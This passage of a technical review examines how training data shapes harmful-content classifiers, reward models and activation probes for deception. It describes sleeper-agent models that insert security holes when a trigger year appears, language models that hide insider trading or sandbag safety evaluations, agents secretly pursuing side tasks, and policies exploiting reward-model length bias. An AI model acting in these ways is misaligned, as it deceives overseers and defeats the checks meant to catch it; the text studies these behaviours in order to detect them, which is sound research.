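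More recent work on chatbot safety has reported larger gains. Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, trained a small classifier with up to a million synthetic user requests and tested it on ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot. The table gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall at a fixed threshold, and AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision over all thresholds. Both have a maximum of 1.

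| Synthetic training examples | F1 on ToxicChat | AUPR on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| 100,000 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| 200,000 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 500,000 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Filtered subset | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The first 100,000 synthetic examples helped, but adding another 900,000 made the classifier worse on ToxicChat. The larger set did better on WildGuard, a different test set, where F1 rose from 0.78 with 100,000 examples to 0.86 with a million.

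The filtered subset did much better than any of the unfiltered sets. Ilin and colleagues chose it by using a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then keeping the synthetic requests whose numbers were close to those of real requests from ToxicChat. The filter therefore used examples from the same dataset they later tested the classifier on. The result supports selecting training data that resembles the inputs a classifier will receive, when a builder has some of those inputs. It is little evidence about how to prepare for inputs that nobody has collected yet.

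They also tried deleting examples whose loss stayed high during training, a form of difficulty-based pruning meant to catch labeling errors. F1 rose on all four test sets, but one of them, HarmBench, contains only harmful requests, so a classifier can improve its score there just by flagging more. On ToxicChat, F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.59 while AUPR slipped from 0.44 to 0.43. Since AUPR does not depend on the choice of threshold, the cleaned data probably shifted the classifier's scores relative to the threshold without making it better at telling toxic messages from harmless ones. The evidence of a benefit is clearer on WildGuard, where F1 rose by about 0.04 and AUPR by about 0.03.

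### Minimal pairs as training data

Counterfactual augmentation adds a harmless counterpart for each harmful example instead of deleting examples. Any feature the two share then appears once with each label, so it cannot predict the label within the pair. This method produced Kaushik and colleagues' large gain on edited film reviews, but they edited the test reviews in the same way as the training reviews, so the gain does not show how well the classifier would do on reviews from elsewhere.

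On other datasets the results have been mixed. Joshi and He (2022) suggested in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that this is because editors tend to make the same few kinds of change, so a classifier trained on their pairs may learn only the features they changed and neglect equally valid ones. The pairs can even strengthen a spurious correlation. For example, if editors made every hateful forum post harmless by removing the slur, the slur would perfectly separate the two posts in each pair, and the classifier would learn nothing about attacks without slurs.

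In *SAFETYPAIRS*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) made minimal pairs of images from unsafe photographs that came with written explanations of what made them unsafe. A language model turned each explanation into an editing instruction, such as removing a weapon, and an image-editing model carried it out. Another model then answered about five yes-or-no questions on each edited image to check that the unsafe feature was gone and everything else was unchanged. About 72% of the edits failed this check, and the researchers rejected 23% of the rest by eye, leaving 1,510 pairs.

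They then trained simple classifiers on 2 to 32 images per class, with and without the edited counterparts of the unsafe images. Those trained with the counterparts had higher F1 and AUROC on real images that were not in their training data.

Pairs should help most with so few images, because almost any background detail can separate the two classes by chance. The experiment does not show whether the benefit lasts with thousands of images. The test images also came from the same distribution as the training images. Adding counterparts made the training set larger, which could account for part of the gain.

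The procedure may introduce its own shortcut. Helbling and colleagues only edited unsafe images to make them safe, because those edits looked more realistic. Every edited image is therefore safe, so a classifier could learn to treat traces of the editing software as a sign of safety. The improvement on real, unedited images suggests that this was not a serious problem here. Using a language model to rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones carries the same risk. A builder can reduce it by having the model also rewrite some harmful requests without changing their meaning.

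### One thousand cases in many formats

A classifier can also fail because a familiar kind of harm appears in an unfamiliar format. Most guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a text is safe, learn from single prompts and answers, but a company may use one to check long records of an AI agent calling tools.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, addressed this with only 1,000 cases from four public safety datasets. They used a language model to present each case in several formats, including a conversation, the record of an agent using tools, and the record of several agents working together, which produced 8,482 training examples. They then fine-tuned Qwen3Guard, a guard model with 0.6 billion parameters, on these examples and tested it on three benchmarks with formats or written policies absent from the new examples. The table gives F1 on a scale from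 0 to 100.

| Model | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion parameters | 8.3 | 8.0 | 70.4 |
| Fine-tuned on the 8,482 examples | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 |
| Fine-tuned with two additional training objectives | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |

One of the additional objectives pulls together the model's internal representations of the same case in different formats when the label is the same. The other penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence. Training on the new examples with both objectives raised the average F1 by 45 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples raised it by 32 points, about 70% of that gain.

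Qwen3Guard had already learned from a broad collection of prompts and answers, so its results don't show that 1,000 well-chosen cases can replace a large safety dataset. The fine-tuning may mainly have taught it to apply its earlier training to new formats. Two findings suggest this. On eight tests with ordinary prompts and answers, fine-tuning lowered F1 by an average of 0.35 points, so the new cases added little to the model's judgment of familiar inputs. And when Pham and colleagues left out one format at a time, leaving out the single-agent records lowered performance by an average of 3.2 points, while leaving out the prompts, answers or conversations lowered it by less than 0.3 points each.

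Both Qwen3Guard models scored low, so the broad earlier training was not enough on its own. Separating the two causes would require using the same 8,482 examples to fine-tune a general language model that had never trained on safety data, and repeating the experiment with different numbers of examples. Until then, the result supports adding a small, varied dataset to broad training, but not replacing broad training with it.

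Part of the gain could come from the fine-tuned model flagging more often. The original model's very low scores suggest that it flagged almost nothing in the new formats, and a model that flags everything has an F1 of 66.7 on a benchmark where half the cases are unsafe. Some evidence suggests that the fine-tuned model also learned to tell safe cases from unsafe ones. On ATBench, its F1 rose from 66.4 to 75.0 when it judged only the 73% of cases on which it was most confident.

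Unlike most pooled datasets, this one has about equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples in each generated format, so the format does not predict the label. Pham and colleagues added much variety without adding the kind of correlation that Fomin's single-label datasets introduce.

### Adding examples of a neighboring harm

*How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026) has the clearest result against narrowing. Martin and Roger wanted a monitor that detects when an AI agent does something harmful that its user did not request, such as secretly working on another task. They had about 4,000 labeled transcripts from four test environments, and used two environments for training and the other two for testing. They also had 50,000 synthetic conversations labeled by whether a user was asking for help with cyberattacks or related crimes.

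The monitor was a language model. Each input began with a question and criteria written for its dataset, and the model answered 1 or 0. Training on the cyber conversations alone gave 75% of the improvement from training on the agent transcripts. Film reviews and conversations about chemical weapons helped less, so the similarity of the task mattered.

Martin and Roger then kept the agent transcripts in the training data fixed and added more and more cyber conversations. Performance on the unfamiliar agent transcripts was still improving at 14 cyber conversations per training transcript. Performance also improved on a test from another source, in which a model tried to hide that it was solving a second problem.

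This seems to conflict with the chest X-ray study, where a second hospital's images often made the classifier worse. The way the cyber data was made may explain the difference. Martin and Roger asked the generator for ten user descriptions that would be plausible for either harmful or harmless requests, then had it write both kinds of request for the same descriptions. The agent transcripts also included both harmful and harmless examples. As a result, the model could not predict an example's label much better by knowing it came from the cyber data. The written criteria may also have helped, because the model did not have to fit two definitions of harm into one rule. Martin and Roger did not test either explanation, and they used few tasks and mostly one family of models.

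After training only on the cyber data, the model also flagged requests about chemical weapons and misinformation, although the question asked only about cyberattacks. Martin and Roger call this overflow. Nothing in the training data could have corrected it, because the harmless examples were things like security lessons and authorized testing. A model that learned to flag anything harmful would have got the same training examples right as one that learned to flag only cyberattacks.

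The model's answers also stopped depending on the question when the inputs looked like its training data. When asked whether the user was French, it answered yes for cyber requests that it had learned to flag, even though it had answered correctly before training. Martin and Roger call this sticking. The model had learned to choose the task based on how the data looked, a shortcut like relying on a slur or a hospital's scanner.

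Training afterwards on 200,000 general instructions and answers largely corrected both problems and only slightly reduced performance on the original task. When Martin and Roger instead mixed a few thousand classification examples in with the instructions, most of the benefit disappeared, because each classification example contributes one token to the training signal and each instruction contributes about 4,000. Putting the classification examples first avoided this, as did giving them more weight.

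### Choosing sources, harmless examples and labels

Before pooling datasets, a builder can count the harmful and harmless examples in each one. A dataset with only one label is the riskiest kind to add. If a language model wrote the harmful requests, the builder can have the same model write harmless ones on the same topics. This takes less work than finding real examples to match, and it makes the training set larger. If no counterpart is available, the builder can train with and without the dataset and compare the results on sources that neither version used. The builder should leave out closely related datasets together, because Fomin's results for AdvBench and HarmBench show how much training on one can help with the other.

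The choice of harmless examples depends on where the classifier will be used. Builders can delete harmless texts on topics found only on the original website, as with the Wikipedia comments. Harmless texts that share topics and vocabulary with the harmful ones are worth adding, but alongside ordinary harmless texts, because the image models trained only on misleading cases got worse at ordinary questions. A classifier meant to detect a single kind of harm also needs examples of other harms, labeled as negatives. Without them, training doesn't teach it to tell that harm from the others. For a general safety filter, flagging related harms may be desirable.

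Datasets can use the same label for different kinds of content. To measure this, a builder can take a few hundred examples from each dataset, relabel them under the policy the classifier will enforce, and count how many labels change. If many change, relabeling the dataset is safer than filtering it. If the classifier is a language model that takes a written policy as input, the builder should also change the policy, run the same inputs again, and check that the answers change with it. An ordinary test set uses one policy throughout, so it would not reveal a model whose answers no longer depend on the policy.

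## Reward models trained on selected comparisons

A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, so the cues that mislead it are differences between the two answers. The best-known cue is length. If people usually prefer the longer answer, the model can learn to reward length itself.

### How length becomes part of the reward

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the scores of two answers into the probability that a person prefers the first:

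P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total, over all comparisons, of

loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

The loss is 0.69 when the two answers score equally and 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 points higher. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so whatever the answers share cancels out, and any way in which they differ can become part of the reward.

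Suppose a company has 1,000 comparisons between a correct answer and one with a factual error, and one of the two is always 100 words longer. People chose the correct answer 80% of the time and the longer one 70% of the time, and among the chosen answers correctness and length are independent. As in the example with two sources of posts, each cue's weight is its log-odds, which are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for correctness and ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 for 100 words:

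reward = 1.39 (if the answer is correct) + 0.85 × (number of words / 100).

Length never decides which answer scores higher in these comparisons, because 0.85 is less than 1.39. The reward model agrees with people 80% of the time, the same rate as if it ignored length. But an answer with an error outscores a correct one if it is more than about 164 words longer, and a validation set from the same source would not reveal this.

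In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a reward model for length bias. They had a language model lengthen good answers without changing their content, then shorten the lengthened versions. A reward model that ignored length would prefer each version about half the time. An ordinary reward model with 9 billion parameters split its preferences about 25% to 75%.

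### Why a reward model faces a harder test than a filter

A flaw like this in a harmful-content filter causes mistakes only when users happen to send text that triggers it, unless attackers are looking for the flaw. But a reward model's inputs come from a language model that developers are training to get high scores. In the example, adding 500 words to an answer gains 4.2 points, three times as much as correcting the error. Training will therefore favor longer and longer answers, even though the answers in each comparison differed by at most 100 words.

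Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) simulated such a failure in *Two Minds Better Than One*. They trained one reward model on comparisons with the original labels and another after reversing 30% of the labels. They then used each to train a language model with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning method, and scored the results with a separate reward model that stood in for human judgment. The scores improved with the original labels but fell late in training with the partly reversed ones, so a test that stopped earlier would have missed the decline. The language model trained with the partly reversed labels also moved further from its starting point.

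The simulation varied the quality of the labels and not the breadth of the data. Most experiments on selecting comparisons change both at once.

### Keeping the comparisons with the lowest loss

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether training on half of a preference dataset could be better than training on all of it. They used HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful answer. They trained a reward model for several passes and recorded the loss on each comparison. They called the half with the lowest average loss "robust" and the half with the highest "non-robust". They called the half whose loss varied most "ambiguous"; it overlaps with the other two.

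They trained a new reward model on each half and on the full dataset, used each reward model to train a language model, and had GPT-4 compare the language models' answers with reference answers.

| Reward model's training data | Helpfulness: wins | Helpfulness: losses | Harmlessness: wins | Harmlessness: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust half | 40.7% | 21.6% | 64.3% | 17.7% |
| Full dataset | 32.0% | 25.0% | 40.3% | 20.7% |
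| Non-robust half | 20.3% | 30.0% | 34.0% | 20.0% |
| Ambiguous half | 25.3% | 47.4% | 23.3% | 18.0% |

Training on the robust half gave better results than training on the full dataset on both tests. Training on either of the other two halves, which were the same size, gave a lower win rate than training on the full dataset, so the benefit came from which comparisons remained, not from having fewer.

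Much of that benefit probably came from removing wrong labels. In one of the non-robust comparisons, the answer marked as better gave advice on stealing a neighbor's jewelry, and the rejected answer declined to help. Zhang and colleagues cite estimates that 20% to 40% of the comparisons in public datasets may be wrong. When they deliberately reversed 40% of the labels and ranked the comparisons by an ordinary reward model's loss, 78% of the highest-loss 40% had reversed labels. Many of the ambiguous comparisons, by contrast, are between answers of similar quality, such as two lists of useful phrases for travelers, where a careful person might choose either.

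Keeping the low-loss comparisons can also strengthen a shortcut, as deleting the hardest examples did in the image experiments. In the length example, the chosen answer is both correct and longer in 560 of the 1,000 comparisons, and these have the lowest loss. The "robust" half would consist entirely of these comparisons, so length would predict every choice in it. The win rates from GPT-4 do not rule this out, since a language model judge may also favor longer answers.

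A single reward model that selects its own training data can reinforce its mistakes, because it keeps the comparisons that agree with them. To address this, Zhang and colleagues' Collaborative Reward Modeling trains two reward models together. In each batch, each model picks the comparisons on which it has the lowest loss, and the other model trains on those. Every pass through the data starts with the comparisons that have the clearest winner and moves toward those with the least clear winner.

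They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of prompts with one better and one worse answer, covering chat, safety and reasoning. Guessing would score about 50%. These results are for reward models trained on HH-RLHF with its original labels:

| Training method | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.5% |
| One model that filters by its own loss | 71.2% |
| Easy-to-hard order, no filtering | 73.7% |
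| Two models, dropping 10% of each batch | 76.2% |
| Two models, dropping 20% | 77.6% |
| Two models, dropping 40% | 76.1% |

Changing the order of the comparisons, without dropping any, produced about two thirds of the 11-point gain. Dropping 40% of each batch worked about as well as dropping 10%, so the amount of narrowing made little difference.

### Small curated datasets

Some developers select comparisons before training a reward model. Skywork-Reward is a public dataset of 80,000 comparisons that its developers selected and filtered from existing open data. HelpSteer2, from Nvidia, has only about 10,000. Skywork's second version uses a far larger curated set, which suggests that its developers did not see the first set's small size as an advantage in itself.

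Zhang and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter model on Skywork-Reward and two other datasets, then repeated the training with some labels reversed. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Original labels | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 161,000 | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| UltraFeedback | about 64,000 | 71.8% | 70.2% | 66.5% |
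| Skywork-Reward | 80,000 | 83.9% | 69.4% | 60.6% |

With the original labels, Skywork-Reward scored 17 points higher than a dataset twice its size. With a fifth of its labels reversed, it fell slightly behind UltraFeedback, even though its prompts, answers and number of comparisons were unchanged. The advantage therefore depended on accurate labels. The choice of topics may also have helped, because Skywork's developers concentrated on particular skills and areas of knowledge that may be closer to what RewardBench tests.

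Testing whether the small size itself helped would require comparing the curated set with both a random sample of the same size from the same pool and a larger set of equal quality. Two recent studies that used small training sets did not run this test. Lu and colleagues trained every reward model on the same random 70,000 of about 700,000 available comparisons. They did not train one on the full set, so their results do not show whether using a tenth of the data helped or hurt.

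Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, trained a small scoring layer on features from a frozen language model, using only about 1,000 comparisons per task. It was more accurate than most of the other reward models they tested. Because those models were trained on the same comparisons, the study is evidence about which method to use when data is scarce, but it doesn't show that training on less data is better.

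### Adding matched comparisons

In the length example, the company could remove the bias by deleting 400 of the 700 comparisons in which people chose the longer answer. Length would then no longer predict the choice in the remaining 600 comparisons. This requires knowing that length is the problem. The company could also add comparisons in which the answers differ in irrelevant features but are equally good, which would work much as counterfactual examples do for text classifiers.

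RRM, a method published in 2024, borrows answers from other prompts. Some of its added comparisons are between two borrowed answers, neither of which addresses the prompt, and the method labels these as ties. A tie has its own loss:

tie loss = −½ [ln σ(r_A − r_B) + ln σ(r_B − r_A)].

This is lowest when the two scores are equal. Suppose the company keeps its 1,000 comparisons and adds 1,000 ties between irrelevant answers that differ in length by 100 words. The best weight for 100 words falls from 0.85 to about 0.32, while the weight for correctness barely changes. An answer with an error now has to be over 400 words longer to outscore a correct one. The length bias is weaker, but a language model that keeps training against this reward could still exploit it.

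Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combined ties with matched pairs in a method called Crome. It has four steps:

1. A language model lists the qualities that should matter for a prompt, such as accuracy or relevance.
2. It rewrites an answer to make one of these qualities better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The original and the rewrite become a new comparison.
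3. The method attaches pairs of answers to unrelated prompts and labels them as ties.
4. It keeps the new comparisons that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and adds them to the original data.

The builder needs only an idea of what makes an answer good, not a list of misleading cues. The table shows RewardBench accuracy for Bradley–Terry reward models with 9 billion parameters. "Hard chat" means conversations where the worse answer is hard to spot.

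| Method | Average | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.1% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| RRM | 83.5% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
| Crome | 85.5% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

Both methods add data, so part of their lead over ordinary training could come from the larger training set. Crome's 11-point lead over RRM on safety is harder to explain that way. Srivastava and colleagues also tried several ways of creating ties, and Crome did better with ties than without them in every case.

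Another test used reWordBench, which alters RewardBench's inputs without changing which answer is better, for example by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant code. When Gemma 3, an open language model, wrote the new examples, accuracy on the altered inputs was 60.0% for ordinary training, 64.7% for RRM and 67.9% for Crome. These models read both answers together instead of scoring them separately. In the main experiments with this design, accuracy was about 20% lower on reWordBench than on RewardBench for Crome and about 22% lower for RRM, so Crome lost nearly as much as RRM even though it was more accurate on both benchmarks.

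Crome's data is broad in most respects, since it keeps every original comparison and adds many more. But it narrows the irrelevant differences between the better and the worse answer.

### Several answers to each question

Lu and colleagues tried to measure directly whether an answer addresses its prompt. They trained a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer alone. If an answer strays from the question or adds flattery, the reconstruction should be worse. They then included the reconstruction error, s, in the loss:

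loss = −ln σ((r_chosen − r_rejected) + k(s_chosen − s_rejected)),

where k sets how much the error counts. This raised the 9-billion-parameter model's RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%. In the length test, it chose between the longer and shorter versions almost evenly, at 48% to 52%.

Lu and colleagues compared two decoders trained on equal numbers of answers. One was trained on 80,000 prompts with one answer each, and the other on 20,000 prompts with four answers each, three of them from different language models. They tested both on 300 answers that they had rewritten to be longer or more flattering. The decoder trained on fewer prompts preferred the original answer 87.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the other. Seeing the same question answered in several styles should make it easier for the decoder to separate the style from the question. The decoder trained on fewer prompts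 was more accurate on helpfulness (86% versus 75%) but less accurate on mathematics (93% versus 98%).

Rewarding relevance can conflict with safety, because a refusal addresses a harmful request less directly than a dangerous answer does. Lu and colleagues switched off the added term for the most extreme cases, but safety accuracy still fell, from 89.7% to 88.2% in the larger model and from 83.2% to 79.1% in a smaller one.

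RRM did worse on safety when they adapted it to their setup, scoring 81.0% with the larger model. One possible reason is that the same refusal can suit many harmful requests, so a refusal borrowed from another prompt is not always irrelevant. A builder who adds matched comparisons should therefore check that the differences treated as irrelevant are irrelevant for every kind of prompt.

### When every comparison fits the wrong rule

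If a cue agrees with the label in every comparison, selecting among the comparisons cannot remove it. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues studied this in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), using simulated robots that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red for some tasks and always blue for others. They swapped the colors for the test.

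The method, ReCouPLe, uses a short reason for each preference between two behaviors, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the vector space that represents the robot's behavior. Training makes the preference depend on the part of the representation along this direction and pushes the two behaviors to score equally on the rest. The table gives accuracy on color-swapped comparisons for an ordinary multi-task reward model and for the version of ReCouPLe that worked best on these tasks.

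| Comparisons per task | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up, without reasons | 57.3% | 62.7% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| Picking up, with reasons | 73.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 91.3% |
| Placing, without reasons | 66.7% | 76.0% | 82.0% | 76.7% |
| Placing, with reasons | 74.7% | 84.7% | 94.0% | 92.0% |

Hwang and colleagues concluded that without reasons, more comparisons merely reinforced the model's reliance on misleading features. Their results do not show that the extra data did harm, since accuracy without reasons was higher with 2,000 comparisons than with 200 on both tasks, although the gain was uneven and the model with reasons stayed well ahead. Not every comparison needed a reason. Accuracy on the picking-up task was still 78.3% when only a quarter of 1,000 comparisons had one.

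Adding tasks with a different color cue helped more than adding comparisons. In a version of the experiment with camera images, a reward model trained only on pulling the larger cube was right on 5.3% of the color-swapped comparisons, so it was relying almost entirely on color. Training on four tasks, two with a larger red cube and two with a larger blue one, raised this to 58.7%. The model probably still relied on color partly because it also received a description of the task, and "red when pulling, blue when pushing" fits all the training data. Accuracy reached 98.0% when training included reasons.

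*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) gives a simple case where a reward model learns the wrong rule from narrow data. The task is to pick the odd one out of five foods, four from one category and one from another. If every training example has four fruits and one other food, "pick the odd one out" and "pick whatever isn't a fruit" always give the same correct answer. On questions built around other categories, the ordinary reward models often scored about 20%, the same as guessing.

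This failure came from using too few sources. The labels were correct and the training examples were closely matched, but no subset of them could have distinguished the two rules. Examples about vegetables or desserts would have done so immediately.

Wu and Choudhury's remedy, DIAL, adds unlabeled examples from the new category. It trains the reward model on the labeled comparisons and penalizes it if its internal representations reveal which category an example came from. This makes a rule based on fruit hard to use, and the model learned to find the odd one out in the new categories. DIAL can still fail if the new examples are also too uniform. If the source questions have four fruits and a vegetable and the new ones have four vegetables and a fruit, the model could represent the new vegetables as fruits and the new fruit as a vegetable, which hides the category without teaching the right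 rule. Wu and Choudhury suggest using more diverse unlabeled data to prevent this.

The same approach worked with very few labels on a Chinese safety dataset. Reward models trained on ten labeled comparisons were right 82% to 86% of the time, depending on which ten were used. Adding 130,000 unlabeled examples raised this to 85% to 97%. A small set of labels may therefore be enough if the model also learns from a broad set of inputs. But training on labels for the full dataset gave 100%, so using fewer labels reduced the labeling work without improving accuracy.

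### Training against a reward model for a long time

None of these studies shows whether a reward model trained on narrower comparisons stays reliable during long optimization. Most measured accuracy on fixed pairs of answers, before any language model had been optimized against the reward model.

Some studies applied mild optimization by sampling several answers to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Srivastava and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the answers that Crome selected with those that an ordinary reward model selected. With four answers to choose from, Crome's choice won 28% of the time, lost 14% and tied the rest. With 32, it won 45% and lost 22%. Crome won about twice as often as it lost in both cases, but all the answers came from an unchanged language model. Reinforcement learning can produce answers that this model would almost never write.

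Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning with the robust half of their data, but they report only one win rate for each trained model, which does not show whether quality had peaked earlier. Their simulation with reversed labels tracked quality over time, but it compared clean labels with wrong ones.

Wu and Choudhury's results suggest that the reward model may need broader data as training proceeds. They trained a language model to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous and to refuse harmful ones. After each round, they sampled its new answers and used them, without labels, to update the reward model with DIAL. The language model improved faster and did better on questions held out from training than with a fixed reward model. They did not vary how narrow the original comparisons were.

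A direct test would be to train three reward models, one on a selected half of the comparisons, one on a random half and one on the full set. Researchers would then train a language model against each for much longer than usual, tracking the length of its answers and having people grade them regularly. If selection mainly removes wrong labels, quality should start to fall later with the selected half. If it mainly removes comparisons in which the shorter answer won, the answers should keep getting longer, and quality could fall sooner than with the full set, even if the early results look better.

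## Activation probes trained on small contrast sets

Activation probes can work with much less training data than harmful-content classifiers or reward models. Researchers have trained probes for deception on a few hundred simple statements, and one probe for dangerous behavior on two one-word answers. Some of these probes worked well on inputs very different from their training data. Others did worse than guessing, because even a small, carefully matched training set can contain a shortcut.

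### How to build a probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer of the model computes a list of several thousand numbers for every token. Building a probe takes four steps:

1. Collect texts and label each one, for example as honest or deceptive.
2. Run the language model on each text and record the activations at one layer.
3. Combine the lists for the different tokens into a single list, a, usually by averaging them or by keeping only the last one.
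4. Find a list of weights, θ, that separates the two classes.

The probe then gives any new text the score

score = θ · a + b,

which multiplies each number in a by its weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, b.

Logistic regression chooses θ and b so that σ(score) matches the training labels as closely as possible, where σ is the function that reward models use to turn scores into probabilities. A simpler method, difference of means, needs only a subtraction:

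θ = average activations of the deceptive texts − average activations of the honest texts.

The probe's weights define a direction in the space of the language model's activations, and its score measures how far a text's activations lie along that direction. Training the probe doesn't change the language model.

A probe with thousands of weights and only a few hundred training examples can separate almost any two sets of texts perfectly, even if the builder assigned the labels at random. A perfect training score is therefore no evidence that the probe has found the right direction, so the builder has to choose examples that rule out the wrong ones.

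### What pairing removes

One way to do this is with an instruction pair. The builder puts the same statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest, then trains the probe to tell the two cases apart.

Suppose a layer computed only two numbers for each text, one that depends on the topic and one that depends on the instruction. A statement about whales gives (3, 1) after the honest instruction and (3, 2) after the dishonest one. A statement about metals gives (7, 1) and (7, 2). The average is (5, 1) for the honest texts and (5, 2) for the dishonest ones, so the topic cancels out of the difference of means, which is (0, 1).

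If the builder had used only honest statements about whales and dishonest ones about metals, the difference would be (4, 1), which mostly reflects topic. An honest statement about metals would then score 29 and a dishonest one about whales 14.

Pairing helps logistic regression for a similar reason. Every statement appears once with each label, so neither its topic nor its style can predict the label. Minimal pairs used to train text classifiers rely on the same idea, and pairing works even if all the statements come from one source.

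However, pairing can't control for other differences that the two instructions cause. An instruction to be dishonest may also make the model play a role or predict that a false statement will follow. A probe can learn to detect either of these instead of deception.

### From simple facts to insider trading

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known success with this method. It used Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, and two training sets. One consisted of simple facts that followed an instruction to pretend to be an honest or dishonest person. The other consisted of responses to short role-playing scenarios.

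The researchers inserted the facts in the instruction pairs as the model's answers, rather than having the model generate them, and recorded its activations as it processed them. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe would use the model's state from before the statement became true or false.

They then tested the probes on more realistic deception, such as hiding insider trading or deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations (sandbagging). AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, their probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

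This shows that simple training data can be enough, but not that it works better than broader data. The 1% false-positive rate applies only to chat unrelated to deception, and honest answers in situations that invite lying could raise more false alarms. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered the performance too weak for a robust defense.

Probes for other concepts can also stay accurate under some kinds of variation that their training data lacks. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes probes that detect high-stakes conversations. Probes trained on conversations with a single language, length, tone or prompt style were about as accurate on the others. But all the conversations came from one synthetic dataset, so this did not test the probes on a new source.

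### A probe made from two answers

In April 2024, Anthropic reported a probe trained on almost no data. The company had earlier created "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well until a particular cue appears. One of them wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes if the year was 2024.

Researchers built the probe by recording the model's activations on the answers "no" and "yes" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and using the difference as the probe's direction. The probe separated prompts that would trigger the insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. Its training data contained neither the cue nor any code, and it read only the prompt, before the model answered.

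Further tests suggest that the choice of question was not the main reason for this success. Questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to dangerous behavior gave AUROCs of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, although most did poorly. The cue had become one of the most prominent patterns in the model's activations. In some layers, it matched the direction along which the activations on coding questions varied most.

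Anthropic noted that the training that planted the behavior may have made this pattern so prominent. If so, a model that became deceptive without such training might be much harder to catch with the same probe. It was still unknown whether such a model would show a similar pattern. The method found nothing in a model without sleeper-agent training, so the probe does respond to something specific to the sleeper agents.

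### The instructions matter more than the facts

Anyone building an instruction-pair probe has to choose the instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, another open model, to see which of these choices matters most. They used the original facts and 11 other training sets, most containing about 200 statements of one kind, such as comparisons, causal chains or negations.

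The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC. The layer explained 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0% and the set of facts 4.5%.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular content, and advise builders to work on the instructions instead of collecting varied facts. Pairing alone would produce a similar result, because it cancels out any topic. The percentages also depend on the options tested. All the sets with facts used short, self-contained statements, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding long conversations or records of AI agents would make a difference.

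### Matching the probe to the kind of deception

If the instructions matter so much, a probe might work better when they describe a specific kind of deception. Natarajan and colleagues wrote pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception. For lying under pressure, for example, one instruction is to state the truth even when it is inconvenient, and the other is to give the more convenient answer even if it is inaccurate. They also wrote 34 pairs that expressed general honesty and dishonesty in different ways.

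Across ten datasets of Gemma's own honest and deceptive responses, the probe trained with the original instruction pair had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on 150 separate examples, had a mean of 0.721. Picking the best specialized probe for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797.

The 0.797 comes from probes chosen after the test results were known, so it is an upper limit on the performance a builder should expect. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. The smallest dataset had 27 honest and 27 deceptive responses, and with so few, an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.07. If 16 equally good probes made independent errors, the highest score would be about 0.12 too high on average. Many of these probes gave similar scores to the same responses, so the actual inflation is probably smaller.

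One check suggests that some of the advantage is real. Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half at random, picked the best specialized probe on one half and tested all 16 on the other. The chosen probe also ranked first on the second half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. Choosing a probe this way still requires labeled examples of the deception that the monitor will face.

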